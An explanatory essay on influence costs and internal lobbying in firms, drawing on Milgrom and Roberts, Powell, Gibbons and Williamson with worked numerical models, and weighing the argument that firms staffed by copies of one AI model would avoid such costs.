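# Influence costs and internal politics: would AI firms with shared goals outcompete human firms?

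## What are influence costs, and how does the question about AI firms arise?

Influence costs are what an organization loses when its members try to sway its decisions for private benefit, and when it tries to stop them. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts made them part of the theory of the firm in the late 1980s. They wanted to explain why firms stop growing before one big firm does everything, even though managers at the centre can settle disputes and coordinate work. Part of their answer was that people inside a firm lobby whoever has the power to decide, and that the firm loses from this lobbying.

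Some writers have since concluded that a firm staffed by copies of one AI model would outcompete human firms. They reason that people lobby because they have careers and budgets to protect, and that a firm without such people would not bear influence costs.

### Several divisions, one pool of chips

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units or TPUs, and has fewer than its staff want. The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg story, described the search and cloud units competing for chips that researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, also need. Dividing the supply is the job of headquarters, the central decision maker of a firm, which has authority to overrule its divisions. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, spends an hour a week reviewing how much computing each project and team uses, according to the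 website ARPU. An interviewer on the podcast Cheeky Pint asked Pichai how anyone compares a better recommendation system for YouTube with faster growth for Waymo, the self-driving car company under the same parent. Pichai replied that he felt the question more than ever because of the chips.

When any firm has one such budget to split between two divisions, headquarters cannot work out alone what each would do with the money, so it asks the division heads. Each head knows more about the division than headquarters does, and would gain staff, standing and perhaps a bonus from a large share. This is a private stake, meaning a gain or loss that a decision brings to a member and not to the organization. It gives each head a reason to overstate the forecast and to spend the week before the meeting winning over whoever the chief executive listens to.

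Current and former employees described something like this to Bloomberg, saying that access to chips affects which projects they pursue and which leaders they align themselves with. Tom McGrath, a researcher who left Google in 2023, spoke of "the carrot of compute and promo" (promotion). Andrew Dai, another former researcher, said that people who want more computing power often pick short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, Google's main AI model, because leaders find those easier to support.

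None of that proves waste. Google answered that a "rigorous, ongoing process" directs computing to the most important priorities, and steering researchers towards Gemini may be what the company needs. Most of the critics named in the story have left, several to found their own companies. The pressure exists at OpenAI too. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Kim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company's "most intense internal conversations" are about who gets computing power.

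### Two older ideas

Economists already had two tools for such a case. One is the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interest when their interest or information differs from yours. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, divided its costs into what the principal spends on watching and steering the agent, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the loss that remains after both. They studied owners and top managers, but noted that the problem exists "at every level of management in firms". Headquarters, for example, is the principal of a division head. This problem can arise without any politics, as when a division head is lazy, whereas a division head who lobbies may be working very hard.

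The other tool is rent-seeking, which means spending resources to capture existing wealth instead of creating more. Gordon Tullock described it in 1967, and in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003) he illustrated it with a firm that spends $99 to secure a monopoly profit of $100. Krueger named it in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), which studied competition for import licences and similar privileges. She valued these prizes at 7.3 percent of India's national income in 1964, and import licences alone at about 15 percent of Turkey's national product in 1968, but she did not measure how much people wasted in competing for them.

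### The definition and its three categories

Tullock and Krueger wrote mainly about governments. In a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), Milgrom and Roberts argued that such contests can be wasteful even when no government sets them up. Any central authority with discretion invites them, including a chief executive. They had circulated the chapter as a working paper, *Bargaining Costs, Influence Costs and the Organization of Economic Activity* (1988).

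Their definition of influence costs has three parts: what an organization loses because its members try to sway decisions "for their private benefit", what it loses when they succeed, and what it loses by acting to restrain them. They call the attempts themselves, meaning the time, effort and ingenuity that members spend on swaying decisions this way, influence activities.

Influence costs arise even under honest and wise managers, because these managers still rely for information on the people their decisions affect and, as formal models of lobbying make precise, cannot commit in advance to ignoring it. Milgrom and Roberts separate these costs from those of a manager who meddles because managing is the job, gives a post to a protégé, or takes a bribe, since an honest and wise manager would presumably do much less of all three.

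Influence costs fall into three categories. The most obvious is effort that members divert from their work. Candidates for a promotion may neglect their current job while they build credentials that make them look suited to the new one. This category also includes the time employees spend finding out what is on the agenda and how it might affect them, and the risky but profitable investments that managers pass up because failure would look bad.

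Influence costs also include the bad decisions that result. The chapter's example is the United States Congress and the military budget. Congress has to ask the armed services what they need, and it knows that they have reasons to slant the answer. Sometimes a decision maker can correct for a slant. If a division always asks for a fifth too much, headquarters can learn to trim the request. Congress can't do this, because rivalry between the services, officers' career ambitions and real concern for national security can all lie behind the same request, and even a perfect understanding of the motives would not reveal what the officers actually know. Congress therefore bases its decisions on information that is partly wrong.

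The remaining category of influence costs consists of losses from rules that an organization adopts to keep influence down and that would not make sense if nobody lobbied. For example, some universities require their schools to be "tubs on their own bottoms", meaning that each school answers for its own revenue and spending. A dean then gains little by complaining that another school pays better, since money cannot easily move between them. But money also doesn't move when another school has a better use for it. These influence costs are the easiest to overlook because an organization can look peaceful and still lose a lot from good transfers that never happen.

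### What does not count as an influence cost

Influence costs arise only when someone has a private stake in a decision, and much of what people call office politics is something else. Even if nobody's pay, rank or budget depended on the outcome, the two division heads might still honestly disagree. Reading the same forecast, one might put more weight on next year's revenue and the other on a discovery ten years off. There could also be a misunderstanding. If one of them reports demand per month and someone at headquarters reads it as demand per quarter, the money goes to the wrong place. And even when everyone is honest and clear, compiling and reading the forecast takes work.

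Real cases mix politics with poor coordination and honest disagreement. The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), also from Bloomberg, described half a dozen Google coding products under different brands, with DeepMind, Google Cloud, Android and other units each pursuing AI coding in its own way. Despite the headline, much of the story need not involve politics. Kathy Korevec, who oversaw one of the products before leaving for OpenAI, wrote of "smart teams solving similar problems in slightly different ways", which sounds like poor coordination. Former employees described a "philosophical clash" between AI researchers who want to move fast and senior engineers with exacting standards for code, which sounds like honest disagreement. Still, a team whose product survives a merger probably keeps its people and budget, so private stakes may well play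 some part, though we can't tell from the story how large a part.

Meta had a comparable quarrel in 2025, according to a Slashdot summary of reporting by *The New York Times*. Two senior executives, Chris Cox and Andrew Bosworth, wanted Meta's new AI model to improve its feeds and advertising. Alexandr Wang, who ran the team building the model, wanted to catch up with rival models first. Meta had also reportedly asked Bosworth to cut $2 billion from his division's proposed budget to pay for Wang's team, though Meta disputes this. Each side argued for a strategy that would also have served its own part of the company, so an outsider couldn't tell whether they sincerely disagreed about strategy or were fighting over budgets.

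For this reason, counting arguments or hours in meetings does not measure influence costs. Measuring them well requires comparing cases that differ in who stands to gain from a decision, to see what else changes. AI agents could likewise argue without playing politics, and they could misunderstand each other even if there were no politics between them.

### The argument about AI firms

An AI firm is one whose workers and managers are all, or nearly all, AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. They could all be copies of one model. Each running copy, called an instance, has its own instructions and its own context, which is the text and data it has to work with. One instance might run the cloud division and another the research lab, but both would have had the same training. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel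 imagines a Google in which copies of one AI chief executive replace all the middle managers and there is "no principal-agent problem".

The relevant property here is goal coherence. An organization is goal-coherent if all its members, given the same information, would make the same decision for it. Members can lack private stakes and still not be goal-coherent. For example, two selfless managers might differ in how they weigh the next year against the next decade. Goal-coherent members can still disagree when their information differs, so AI instances that have seen different information may recommend different things.

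The case for the AI firm runs in five steps, and it needs all of them.

1. Influence costs are large. Lobbying, the bad decisions it causes and the rules against it use up enough of a human firm's output to matter in competition. If they came to a tiny fraction of revenue, getting rid of them would win nobody a market.

2. Influence costs come from conflicting private stakes. Members lobby because pay, promotion, status or budget depends on the decision, and because one member's gain is often another's loss. Without those stakes the lobbying would stop.

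3. Copies of one AI model lack such stakes. An instance draws no salary and has no career, and it starts with the same goals as the instance it is dealing with. This has to hold even when the two occupy different posts and work from different instructions.

4. A firm without influence costs gains a net advantage. It can drop the protective rules, take its divisions' reports at face value and move money to wherever it does most good. The word "net" matters: the gain has to exceed any new costs that come with staffing a firm this way.

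5. Markets turn that advantage into dominance. The mechanism is market selection, the growth of more profitable firms and the shrinking or exit of less profitable ones. AI firms would undercut human firms, take their customers and expand, and the form would spread as Patel expects, with AI firms "selected-for at unprecedented speed".

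## Why can't a firm simply ignore internal lobbying?

Headquarters can announce that it will ignore lobbying, but it often has good reason to break that promise when the time comes. The same problem often defeats the harsher remedy of punishing anyone who lobbies. Milgrom and Roberts considered both remedies in their chapter in Alt and Shepsle's edited volume, and they assumed that firms use them wherever they work. If ignoring lobbying worked reliably, human firms could keep it from wasting time and misleading headquarters, and the case for AI firms would lose much of its force.

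### A promise that headquarters would break

Suppose two division heads share one budget. In January, headquarters announces that it will split the money evenly in June and that neither head needs to make a case for more. If both believed this, they would spend the spring running their divisions. In May, one of them presents a study to argue that an extra $10 million would earn twice as much in her division as in the other. She would not have spent three weeks on it if she had nothing to gain, but headquarters cannot recover that time now. It can only decide where the money will earn the most, and the study is relevant to that decision. If headquarters cares about the firm, it will read the study and may well move some of the money.

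Both heads can work out in January that headquarters will read whatever is on its desk in June, so they both start writing studies, just as they would have without the announcement.

Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, meaning that it is the best plan in advance but not when the time comes to carry it out. This can happen even if headquarters is strong and impartial. By June, breaking the promise is good for the firm, and the heads lobby because they know that.

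The people who hold the facts headquarters needs are often, as Milgrom and Roberts point out, the ones its decision affects, so headquarters may have no disinterested source for those facts. A firm also can't easily bind itself with a written contract, because nobody can write one that covers every circumstance that might arise. Someone must keep the discretion to deal with whatever the contract leaves out, and people will lobby that person.

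The same reasoning bears on the economist Oliver Williamson's question of why a large firm can't do everything that a collection of small firms can do, and more. It could leave its divisions alone, as if they were independent, and step in only where that helps, which economists call selective intervention. This works only if headquarters can consider stepping in and decide against it without changing anyone's behaviour. Milgrom and Roberts argue that no real headquarters can do this, because once the divisions know that it may step in, they spend effort on bringing that about or preventing it.

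One example is Tenneco, then the largest conglomerate in America, which bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston had paid its key people large bonuses tied to production. Within a year Tenneco had lost 34 percent of Houston's managers, 25 percent of its exploration staff and 19 percent of its production people, and it could not keep Houston as a distinct unit. A Tenneco executive said the company had to "apply the same standard of compensation to everyone".

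Employees in Tenneco's other divisions may have envied Houston's pay and made an exception for Houston hard to maintain. Tenneco's executives may also have seen a chance to save on wages and not believed Houston's warnings, which would be a mistake rather than an influence cost. Milgrom and Roberts think both probably played a part, but the departures alone don't show how much each contributed. The case does illustrate that a resolution not to interfere is worth little when the people who made it keep the power to interfere.

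### Why employees have a stake in the firm's decisions

Nobody would lobby if everyone were equally well off whatever the firm decided, as they would be in a simple model of the labour market. In a sole-authored 1988 article, Milgrom traced employees' stake in the firm's decisions to the cost of changing jobs.

Suppose a firm has to post one of two equally good engineers to a remote plant, and either would pay $10,000 to avoid going. If the engineers could change employers without losing anything, the firm would have to pay whichever one it sent about $10,000 extra, or that engineer would leave for an equally good job without the posting. With the extra pay, neither would mind going, so neither would have a reason to lobby.

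Now suppose that changing employers costs an engineer $30,000 in moving expenses, lost seniority and time out of work. The firm can send one of the engineers without any extra pay, and she will stay, because being sent leaves her only $10,000 worse off. If both engineers see this coming, each will spend several thousand dollars' worth of effort trying to persuade the manager to send the other. The firm gets nothing in return, because it doesn't matter to the firm which of them goes.

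Decisions made after hiring therefore create winners and losers, even in a firm that pays everyone the market rate on the first day. Ordinary people will lobby over a decision if it affects them and leaving would be worse than putting up with it. Milgrom concluded that firms should limit managers' discretion most over decisions like the posting, which matter a great deal to employees and very little to the firm.

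The firm could pay the $10,000 anyway, and compensation policies that leave employees closer to indifferent do reduce lobbying. But to set the right amount, the firm has to find out how much each engineer dislikes the plant, and both engineers have a reason to exaggerate once their pay depends on the answer.

### Promotions and credentials

In another model from 1988, Milgrom and Roberts combine the commitment problem and the private stake in the case of a promotion. A firm must fill a key post from among its own employees. It wants the person who will do best there but can't directly observe who that is. Each candidate divides working time between the current job and building credentials, such as by taking training courses. The credentials carry some real information about who would suit the post. Each candidate wants the post even if someone else would do better in it.

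The firm would get the most current work out of its candidates by promising the post to whoever is most productive now. But once the year's work is done, the firm wants the candidate who looks best qualified for the new job. Milgrom and Roberts write in their later chapter that decision makers would "want to renege". The candidates foresee this and move hours from their current work to their credentials. If two rivals each spend five of those hours a week on courses, neither gains on the other, and the firm loses ten hours of work a week.

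The promise to ignore credentials fails because they are informative. If they were worthless, the firm would have no reason to look at them at the end of the year, and nobody would bother to collect them. A firm is therefore most exposed to this kind of lobbying when the lobbyists' credentials contain useful information.

### Why lobbying survives when it fools nobody

In these cases lobbying is worthwhile because it can change the decision. A headquarters with some experience will also learn to discount what it hears. Richard Cyert and James March, two early students of how firms decide, noted in 1963 that slanted reports and corrections for the slant go together, and they called the correction "interpretive adjustment". Michael Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, quotes them and shows that lobbying continues despite the correction,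 even when it no longer fools anyone.

The logic goes back to a model of careers by Holmstrom (1999). Employers learn how able a worker is by watching her performance, and set later wages accordingly. She can look more able by raising her current performance in ways they don't observe, such as working harder than usual. Employers know this and discount her performance to allow for it, so if she stopped, she would look less able than she is. Economists call it signal jamming when people spend effort on shifting a signal that others use to judge something, and the others correct for it. Holmstrom's employer at least gets some extra work out of this, while a firm whose managers slant their forecasts gets nothing comparable.

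Robert Gibbons (2009), in *Inside Organizations*, used this logic to reduce Milgrom and Roberts's argument to a single decision about how much capital headquarters should give a division head. The right amount depends on how productive the project is, which neither of them knows, and the head always wants somewhat more than that amount. Before headquarters decides, both see a public signal, such as a market study, which the head can secretly work to make look better. Headquarters subtracts the inflation it expects, then combines the adjusted study with what it already believed.

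Some numbers make the trap visible. Let the head always want $2 million more than headquarters thinks right, and let headquarters raise the budget by 50 cents for each extra dollar that the study appears to justify. Count the head's loss as half the square of the gap between the budget she wants and the one she gets, in millions. Count the cost of her effort as half the square of the amount by which she inflates the study. (Chance errors in the study add the same loss in every case below, so they can stay out of the sum.)

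If headquarters took the study at face value, an honest head would have a loss of 2. Inflating the study by $0.8 million would raise her budget by $0.4 million and reduce her total loss, including effort, to 1.6. Headquarters would learn to subtract the $0.8 million. She would then do best to inflate by $0.96 million and, once headquarters subtracted that too, by $0.992 million. The process settles at $1 million, where headquarters subtracts exactly what she adds. Her budget is then, on average, what an honest study would have brought her, but her total loss is 2.5 because it includes 0.5 for the effort of inflating the study.

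Stopping doesn't help her, because headquarters can't see that she has stopped and still takes $1 million off a study that now contains no inflation. Her budget drops by half a million and her loss rises to 3.125. She would be better off if she could prove her honesty, but headquarters can't see how much she lobbies, which is also why it can't punish her for it. Gibbons notes that lobbying cannot be zero, because if headquarters expected none, she would have a strong incentive to start.

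In this model, the head knows no more about the project than headquarters does, so requiring her to report everything she knows truthfully would not help. She can still sway headquarters by influencing the evidence, for example if she helps choose the questions in a market study or the comparison firms in a forecast.

### Powell's model: two managers and two decisions

Powell extended this reasoning to two managers who depend on each other. One makes the inputs for a product and would like customers to value its durability, while the other sells the product and would like them to value its novelty. They have to choose the direction of a marketing campaign. Both want the product to succeed, which depends on what consumers prefer. Neither manager knows those preferences for certain, but either can, for instance, change the wording of a focus group's questions.

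The model has two decisions, which could be the advertising and the packaging. It runs as follows.

1. The managers agree who will control each decision. One may control both (unified control), or each may control one (divided control). They can't agree in advance on the decisions themselves.
2. Each manager secretly chooses how much effort to put into tilting the evidence. An effort of e costs ½e².
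3. Both managers see the same signal. It equals the true state of the world, plus the two managers' efforts, plus random noise. The efforts can push the signal up or down.
4. Whoever controls a decision makes it immediately, and the managers can't bargain over it any more.
5. Each manager bears a loss from both decisions, including any that the other made.

For each decision, a manager's loss is (a/2) × (d − s − b)², where d is the decision, s is the true state, b is the manager's bias, and a is how much the manager cares. The manager's ideal decision is therefore s + b. The disagreement between the two managers, D, is the difference between their biases, which is how far apart their ideal decisions would be if both knew the true state.

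A manager in control subtracts both managers' efforts from the signal, uses the result to estimate the state, and adds the bias. The estimate puts a weight w on the signal, equal to the signal's precision (one over its variance) divided by the sum of that precision and the precision of the managers' prior beliefs. This weight lies between 0 and 1, and is 0.5 if the signal is as precise as the prior beliefs.

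The amount of lobbying follows from comparing what a little more effort brings with what it costs. On average the other manager's decision misses the lobbying manager's ideal by D. Because the loss grows with the square of the miss, moving the decision slightly closer is worth a × D per unit of distance. One more unit of effort moves the signal by one unit and the decision by w units, so it is worth a × D × w for each decision that the manager doesn't control. For decisions that the manager does control it is worth nothing, since people know their own effort and can't fool themselves. On the other side, when effort already stands at e, one more unit costs e. The manager stops where gain and cost are equal:

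**effort = (decisions not controlled) × (how much the manager cares) × (disagreement) × (weight on the signal)**

Powell proved that the model has exactly one equilibrium for each way of dividing control, and that the managers' efforts in it follow this formula. As common sense suggests, managers lobby more when they care more, disagree more or have less control. More surprisingly, they lobby harder over a precise study than over a vague one, because a more precise signal gets more weight and so is more worth tilting. They also lobby harder when everyone knew little to begin with.

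### A worked example

Let both managers care by 1, let them disagree by 2, and let the weight on the signal be 0.5.

Under divided control, each manager has one decision to influence and puts in an effort of 1 × 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1. The influence cost is ½ × 1² = 0.5 per manager, or 1 in total.

Under unified control, the manager in charge has no one to lobby and so puts no effort into lobbying. The other manager has two decisions to influence, so their lobbying effort is 2 × 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 2, and its cost is ½ × 2² = 2.

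Total lobbying effort is 2 either way, but the loss is twice as large when one person makes all of it. Powell explains that managers give up their least useful tasks first, so a manager who lobbies a lot ends up giving up important ones too. His example is IBM, which took power away from its personal computer division in 1984. The division's head then regularly spent several days a week at headquarters in Armonk, New York, "taking care of internal political and operational issues", while others ran the division in Florida. That phrase covers ordinary coordination as well as politics, so those days are an upper limit on the time spent lobbying.

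Unified control can still be better if one manager has more at stake. If the first manager's caring rises to 1.5 and the other's stays at 1, giving both decisions to the first manager still produces an influence cost of 2, against about 1.6 under divided control. But it spares the manager who cares more from living with the other's choice, and that benefit outweighs the extra lobbying.

### What the formula leaves out

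In this model, lobbying wastes time but doesn't make decisions worse, because each manager knows the other's bias exactly, works out the other's effort and corrects for it. Powell chose this setup to isolate the loss from wasted effort. Real decision makers often can't correct for the lobbying they hear, as with Congress and the armed services, and then the firm also suffers from bad decisions. The formula understates the damage by leaving out that harm. It may also overstate the damage, because Powell rules out lobbying that brings useful facts to light.

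In the model, neither manager has private information, although lobbying in a real firm usually draws on what only one side knows. In an appendix, Powell solves a version in which each manager privately learns part of the true state before choosing how much to tilt the evidence. In one equilibrium of that version, the same formula holds with a signal weight of 1. The manager without control in the example would then put in an effort of 4, raising the cost from 2 to 8, and would still fool nobody.

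The model also has no neutral headquarters above the two managers. Powell suggests that an unbiased but uninformed person there might decide well but would attract a lot of lobbying, because the managers would control neither decision. The managers also don't meet again after the two decisions. People who expect to work together for years might restrain themselves to preserve goodwill, though Powell doubts that this would be enough when a decision is very important.

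### What happens when the disagreement shrinks

Effort is proportional to disagreement, and the influence cost is proportional to the square of effort. Halving the disagreement therefore cuts the influence cost to a quarter, and reducing the disagreement from 2 to 0.2 cuts the cost to one hundredth.

| Disagreement | Divided control: effort of each manager | Divided control: total cost | Unified control: effort of the manager without control | Unified control: total cost |
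|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the model, managers who don't disagree don't lobby, however much they care, however much weight they put on the evidence and whoever is in charge. A goal-coherent organization has zero disagreement in the model, so it would have no influence costs. It would also have no commitment problem, because headquarters doesn't need to promise to ignore anyone when nobody has a reason to slant what it hears. Copies of one AI model would not have to agree perfectly for an AI firm to benefit, because waste rises with the square of disagreement. If they disagreed a tenth as much as human managers do, and were otherwise in the same position, they would waste a hundredth as much.

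Because the formula multiplies four factors, a firm can also reach zero by setting one of the others to zero, but doing so has drawbacks. If it puts no weight on the signal, it ignores new evidence and decides on what it already believed. It can try to make its managers indifferent to the outcome, as the extra pay did for the engineer, but managers who don't care how a decision turns out have little reason to make it well. Goal coherence lets the firm use new evidence and keep managers who care about the outcome. It doesn't make the evidence any better, so the loss from acting on a noisy signal is the same at every level of disagreement.

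In Powell's accounting, shared goals would also remove the managers' disappointment with decisions, which is a larger loss than the lobbying. When the managers disagree by 2, every decision lies 2 away from what one of them wants. These disappointments add up to 4 under either kind of control, compared with 1 or 2 for the lobbying. An owner might not count them in full, since a manager's regret over a lost pet project doesn't hurt the firm if the project was bad.

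The formula also shows that an AI firm would need goal coherence even if its workers had no salaries or careers and wanted nothing for themselves. Powell assumes that managers disagree because of private benefits such as career prospects, but the formula doesn't depend on why they disagree. Two selfless managers who weigh the next year against the next decade differently will waste as much effort as two careerists who are equally far apart, if each cares about the outcome and can tilt the evidence without the other seeing it. This waste would not count as an influence cost, because neither manager has a private stake, but the firm would lose the same hours.

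## How do firms contain internal politics, and what does that cost them?

Firms contain internal politics by giving people less to gain from lobbying or fewer chances to do it. They promote by seniority, narrow pay differences, limit access to decision makers, set budgets by formula and sell divisions that cause trouble. An AI firm without influence costs could drop these measures, so its potential savings include their cost.

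### Seniority and level pay

When a firm promotes whoever has served longest, employees cannot improve their chances by courting the boss or collecting credentials, because they cannot change the date they joined. The rule is also easy to keep to, since everyone can see when the firm breaks it. But the firm sometimes puts the wrong person in a key post. If length of service is unrelated to talent, a firm with five candidates will pick the best one only a fifth of the time.

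Firms can reduce lobbying for promotions by narrowing pay gaps between ranks. If a promotion raises someone's salary by $5,000 instead of $50,000, they have less reason to spend time lobbying for it. But the smaller raise also rewards good work less, and people whom a rival would pay more will leave. Powell notes a similar trade-off for division heads. When their pay depends only weakly on their own division's results, they have less reason to fight for its budget, but also less reason to run it well.

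In their chapter for Alt and Shepsle, Milgrom and Roberts describe Japanese firms that used both measures. These firms gave key decision makers lifetime employment, paid people of the same age similar salaries, kept executive pay fairly low and promoted largely by seniority. Because decisions about investment or promotion had little effect on any employee's prospects, the firms could involve many employees in them without inviting much lobbying.

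### The limits of the Tenneco case

Many people left Houston Oil and Minerals after Tenneco bought it, apparently because Tenneco insisted on one pay standard for everyone. The fuller account in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985), based on a 1982 press report, is less simple.

Houston had 1,200 employees and Tenneco almost 100,000. Tenneco tried to make an exception for Houston's exploration staff by offering them salaries, bonuses and benefits that others at Tenneco did not get. The staff complained of long delays in settling the details. Meanwhile, independent oil producers were offering them stock options, production bonuses and a share of the royalties on any oil they found, terms that the big oil companies would not or could not match. Williamson attributes the departures mainly to the independents' offers.

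The case can't show that lobbying was the cause. Neither Williamson nor Milgrom and Roberts report that employees elsewhere in Tenneco pressed for Houston's terms, and Tenneco might have kept a single pay standard out of administrative habit. No one knows how many people Houston would have lost to the same rival offers if it had stayed independent.

### Closed doors

A chief executive who never receives a division's study can't be swayed by it, so nobody has a reason to write it. According to Powell, executives can avoid lobbying by filling their schedules, working far from the people who want their attention, handing decisions to sticklers for the rules, or deciding before the useful information arrives. These arrangements are harder to reverse at the last minute than a promise to ignore lobbying.

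An executive shut off from division heads' lobbying also misses their warnings about faulty products and suggestions for improving the work. The head of IBM's personal computer business used to spend days each week at headquarters, and IBM later changed its reporting lines. According to Powell, this reduced the lobbying but also led IBM to lose its early lead in personal computers, though a lead in such a fast-moving industry could slip for many reasons.

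### Fixed budgets

Universities that run their schools as "tubs on their own bottoms" move money between schools only by a set formula. Companies can similarly limit lobbying over budgets with a hurdle rate, the minimum expected return required of every project. With a hurdle of 20 percent, a division head whose project would return 15 percent has no grounds to lobby for it. But if the firm can borrow at 8 percent, it has rejected a profitable project.

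People will also lobby over how the formula is written. Milgrom and Roberts think this lobbying can use fairly few resources if the firm writes the formula long before anyone can tell who will benefit, and if changing it is slow or needs nearly everyone's consent. The same features make an outdated formula hard to correct.

### Selling a troubled division

Lobbying can be especially intense in a division that is losing money. Its managers and staff may lose their jobs, and profits from the parent company's other divisions could cover the losses. A subsidy would also let the division put off becoming more efficient. Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992), in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes*, argue that the prospect of decline and layoffs therefore creates extra influence costs in a firm with several units. Selling the weak unit removes these costs, because its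 staff can no longer appeal to the parent.

They add that these influence costs would be smaller, or absent, in a firm focused on one line of business. This would help explain why the buyers of such units are often already in a related business. Other explanations are possible, since a buyer in the same trade may save money by combining factories and probably has a better idea of what the unit is worth.

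A parent that sells a division gives up the chance to help it when that would be profitable, and to draw on what its employees know. Firms also sell businesses for reasons unrelated to internal politics. When Tenneco put its oil and gas business up for sale in 1988, its chairman, James Ketelsen, cited lower debt and a more focused company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tenneco to Sell Huge Reserves of Oil and Gas*.

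A firm can also avoid the problem by never joining two businesses. Powell cites a study of American airlines by Forbes and Lederman (2009), who argue that this is the main reason large airlines do not own more of the regional carriers that fly for them. Regional carriers pay their staff less, and under common ownership those staff would lobby for the large airline's wages.

### Why change often waits for a crisis

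A reorganization reassigns posts and budgets, so employees who expect one will try to turn it in their favour. *Influence Costs, Structural Inertia, and Organizational Change* (Schaefer, 1998) presents a model in which this lobbying can stop a firm from making changes that would otherwise help it. The influence costs of change are higher when the firm's prospects are good, presumably because there is more to fight over. A prosperous firm may therefore put off a useful reorganization until its survival is at risk. Schaefer offers this to explain the common view that firms need a crisis before they can really change.

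This seems to contradict Meyer and her co-authors, who expect more lobbying when things go badly. But their model is about a weak unit in a firm with other units to draw on, while Schaefer's is about the whole firm's prospects. A failing division has a lot to lobby for when the company is rich, and much less when the whole company is failing.

### Why one large firm can't do everything

If selective intervention worked, two firms could merge and carry on as before, with headquarters acting only when the two would gain from working together. The merged firm would never do worse than the separate firms and would sometimes do better. The same reasoning would apply to every further merger, until one firm made everything.

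Stepping in can be very valuable. Tadelis and Williamson (2012), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, give the example of Boeing's 787 airliner, which was seriously delayed in 2007 because outside suppliers were busy with their own problems and neglected Boeing's. Things improved after Boeing bought the fuselage supplier in 2009.

Williamson once argued that firm size is limited because messages degrade as they pass through a hierarchy. He drew on an experiment by F. C. Bartlett in which eighteen people copied a drawing of an owl, each from the previous person's copy, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat. He gave up this explanation in his 1985 book because a headquarters that leaves its divisions alone doesn't need to pass most messages up and down.

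Milgrom and Roberts argue that if headquarters has the power to intervene when it helps, it can also intervene when it does harm, and some members of the firm gain from harmful interventions. After a merger, the head of an older division may demand that the new division buy its parts, on the grounds that making a few more costs the firm little. The head of the new division has to prepare a defence of its higher salaries and its practice of filling posts from within. When the new division was an independent firm, headquarters had no power over these decisions, so nobody there had to spend time defending them. The merged firm can either put up with this lobbying or restrict headquarters' power to intervene, which also prevents some helpful interventions.

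Williamson later answered that a merger weakens incentives even if nobody lobbies. The owner of a parts maker might sell it to her main customer and stay on as manager, with a promise that she can keep the division's profits. The machines are no longer hers, so she gains by running them hard and skipping maintenance. The customer now controls the accounts and the price it pays for the parts, so it can shrink her profits at will. Since neither can trust the other, they will probably settle on a salary, and the firm loses the effort an owner would have made.

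He illustrates the problem of trust with a story from the economist Branko Horvat about a loss-making computer centre in a socialist enterprise. The council promised the staff a share of any improvement. Results improved so much under a capable new manager that the council cancelled the scheme and divided the surplus as it saw fit, and the centre went back to making losses.

Williamson argues that bureaucracy has other costs besides weak incentives. Managers overrate their ability to handle complicated problems, so they interfere too much. Firms tend to give an internal supplier a second chance where they would drop an outside one, and a supplier that expects forgiveness tries less hard. Managers also trade favours, which can keep a division in business after it stops covering its costs. Trading favours is close to what Milgrom and Roberts call influence, but overconfidence and forgiveness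 can do harm without any lobbying. Williamson calls his examples "merely suggestive", and neither answer rests on measurements of how much each cost limits the size of firms.

The two answers have different implications for a firm without influence costs. If Milgrom and Roberts are right, its headquarters could keep full discretion, hear every proposal and reject most of them without setting off lobbying. The firm could take in businesses that are now better off separate, so it could be larger than today's firms and run with fewer rules. If Williamson is right, the gain depends on what changes besides the lobbying. Managers who shared the firm's goals would look after machines they didn't own, which would also remove much of the incentive problem. But a headquarters that overrated its own abilities would still interfere too much, and in a larger firm it would interfere with more divisions.

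### Why rigid rules aren't proof of waste

Williamson treats bureaucracy as a cost of bringing work inside a firm, whereas Powell calls it "the lesser of two evils", a remedy firms choose for internal politics. In his model of two managers, lobbying rises with disagreement. The model shows how a firm can be badly off and still be right to keep its rules.

The table below extends the earlier worked example. One manager controls both decisions, and how much each manager cares is set to 1. Before any study arrives, their beliefs about the true state have a variance of 1, and a study would be as precise as those beliefs. With the door closed, no study reaches anyone, so the manager in charge decides on prior beliefs alone.

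| Disagreement | Door | Loss from uncertainty | Managers' disappointment | Cost of lobbying | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Open | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | Closed | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | Open | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | Closed | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | Open | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Closed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Disagreement between managers can cause both a closed door and poor results. A firm whose managers disagree by 1 does best with an open door and loses 2.5, while one whose managers disagree by 2 does best with a closed door and loses 6. A consultant who opened the second firm's door to improve its results would instead raise its loss to 7. Powell suggests that this could partly explain why surveys find poor performance in firms with apparently bad management practices.

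Closing the door is a worse remedy when people know little to begin with. If the variance were 4 and a study were again as precise as prior knowledge, closing the door would add 4 to the loss from uncertainty and still save only 2 in lobbying, even in the firm with the larger disagreement.

Powell assumes that firms choose their practices well. But some managers surely keep a bad rule out of habit or because they don't know a better one, and an outsider who removes it does help. Telling a bad rule from a well-chosen one requires knowing how much the firm's members disagree, which can't be inferred from the rule alone.

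A firm whose members share the same goals would lose the study by closing its door and gain nothing in return. But replacing its staff with AI would not by itself make a firm better off without its protective rules. In this example, opening the door helps the firm only if the disagreement is below about 1.4.

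## What happens when divisions compete for the company's money?

When divisions compete for investment money, headquarters may take it from a strong division to placate the manager of a weak one. The firm then loses from a bad investment as well as from the time managers wasted on lobbying. Several studies find that large diversified firms spread investment too evenly, but it is harder to show that internal politics is the reason.

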